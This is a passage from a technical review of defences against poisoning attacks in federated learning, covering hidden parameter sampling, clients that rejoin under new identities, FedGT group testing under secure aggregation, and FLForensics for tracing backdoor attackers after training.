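The server also has to keep secret which parameters it samples. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* tests attackers who run the same forecast as the server and send the forecast values instead of honest ones. When the attackers knew which parameters the server had sampled, adding FLANDERS to plain averaging lowered accuracy from 78% to 65% on MNIST and from 25% to 10% on CIFAR-10. When they had to guess and chose the last layer, FLANDERS lowered accuracy by only two points on each dataset.

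### Clients that return under a new name

The server has to link each update to the client's earlier ones, so a client that rejoins under a new name starts with a clean record. Sybil attackers can do this easily because they can join and leave the system at will (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025, *PRODIGY*). MUD-HoG needs four updates from a client before it can firmly flag it, so an attacker that takes a new name after every three updates would never be firmly flagged.

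The server could ignore the first three updates from every new client. With 10% participation over 40 rounds, an honest client sends four updates on average, and the server would use only about 1.3 of them. The 42% of clients with fewer than four updates would contribute nothing. Making new names hard to get is better where possible. A group of hospitals can check who its members are, but an app open to the public can't easily tell a new user from an old one who has reinstalled it.

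Giving each client a persistent identifier also reduces privacy. The offset that a long history reveals comes from the client's data, so the server learns more about honest clients from the same record it uses to find attackers.

### Secure aggregation

In secure aggregation, each client adds random numbers to its update, and these cancel out when the server sums all the updates. The server learns the total but not what any one client sent, so it can't keep a history for each client.

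*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial solution based on group testing, which finds a few infected people by testing pooled samples. The server assigns clients to overlapping groups, and each group uses secure aggregation separately. The server then tests each group's total for signs of an attack and uses the results to work out which clients are likely to be malicious.

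In one example, five clients form two groups, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 5}. If only the first group tests positive and the tests make no mistakes, clients 2, 3 and 5 are honest, and at least one of clients 1 and 4 is malicious. Telling these two apart would require more groups.

If every group tests positive, FedGT flags every client. In this example, a single attacker causes that only if it is client 2, a 20% chance if every client is equally likely to be the attacker. With two attackers the chance is 80%, because eight of the ten possible pairs affect both groups. The method therefore works best when there are few attackers, and the operator must choose the groups with this in mind.

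Overlap between groups can also reveal more than any single total does. With groups {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2}, the server could subtract the second total from the first to get client 3's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that any arrangement of groups gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients whose updates the server can isolate by combining totals. In the five-client example, $r$ is 3.

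FedGT is designed for up to about 50 clients, such as a group of companies or hospitals. In a reported test with 15 clients and label-flipping on CIFAR-10, it missed few attackers and raised few false alarms after 30 rounds. The attack also succeeded much less often than with a geometric median computed under secure aggregation.

FedGT allows any test of a group's total, so the server could in principle keep a history for each group. Detecting a steady shift would take more rounds, because the noise of all the group's members adds up. In a group of $r$ clients, one attacker's shift $s$ is $s/(\sigma\sqrt{r})$ standard deviations of the total's noise per round, so the server needs $r$ times as many rounds. The earlier shift of half a standard deviation, which took 16 rounds to reach two standard deviations for a single client, would take 48 in a group of three. The total would also include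 the honest members' offsets.

### Detection delay and tracing attackers afterwards

MUD-HoG firmly flagged attackers within the first few rounds of its tests, but every client sent an update in each of those rounds. If a server instead selects 100 of 100,000 clients per round, a client needs 4,000 rounds on average to send four updates, and training may well end before then.

The server can still use the history after training. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, propose FLForensics for cases where a backdoor has got past other defences and someone has noticed an input that the finished model gets wrong. During training, the server saves the model and the clients' updates in certain rounds, called check points. It then estimates how much each client's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer:

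$$s_i = \sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^\top\,\nabla_{t,i}$$

The sum covers the checkpoints in which client $i$ took part. Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the wrong label and $\ell$ is the loss. A high score alone doesn't prove malice. If the backdoor makes the model answer "7", honest clients with many real 7s also push it towards that answer. The server therefore calculates a second score, $s'_i$, for a random input with the same label. Honest clients with many 7s score high on both, while attackers score high mainly on the first.

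The server clusters the clients by these two scores and considers only the clusters with a positive average $s_i$. For each of these, it divides the total of $s'_i$ by the total of $s_i$, and it flags the cluster if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all of them combined. For example, if the attackers' totals are $s=10$ and $s'=2$ and the honest clients' are $s=8$ and $s'=12$, the ratios are 0.2 and 1.5. The combined ratio is 14/18 ≈ 0.78, so the server flags only the attackers.

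If the wrong answer was an ordinary mistake and only the honest cluster existed, that cluster's ratio would equal the overall ratio and the server would flag the cluster. The server therefore needs to confirm that there was an attack before looking for the culprits. Jia and colleagues say that FLForensics can be adapted to check this too.

Storage for FLForensics depends on how many clients take part in each round rather than the total number of clients. With 100 clients per round and the same 10-million-parameter model, each check point takes about 4 GB. Saving fewer check points makes it easier for an attacker to escape. At 10% participation, an attacker has a 35% chance of appearing in none of the check points if ten are saved, and a 1.5% chance if 40 are saved.

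### Evidence from outside simulations

Companies already use federated learning for next-word prediction and credit-risk prediction, but the tests of these detectors are simulations. Some use real data, such as handwriting from different people, but the clients are programs that follow the researchers' schedule. *Model Multiplicity* ran each client in a separate software container, which is closer to a real network, though all the containers were on one workstation.

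Simulations of partial participation also usually select clients at random and independently in each round. Real clients may be available in patterns. Maric and Abbas give the example of satellites, whose orbits determine when they can connect. If some clients are always absent together, the server would have fewer chances to compare them with the others than the calculations above suggest.
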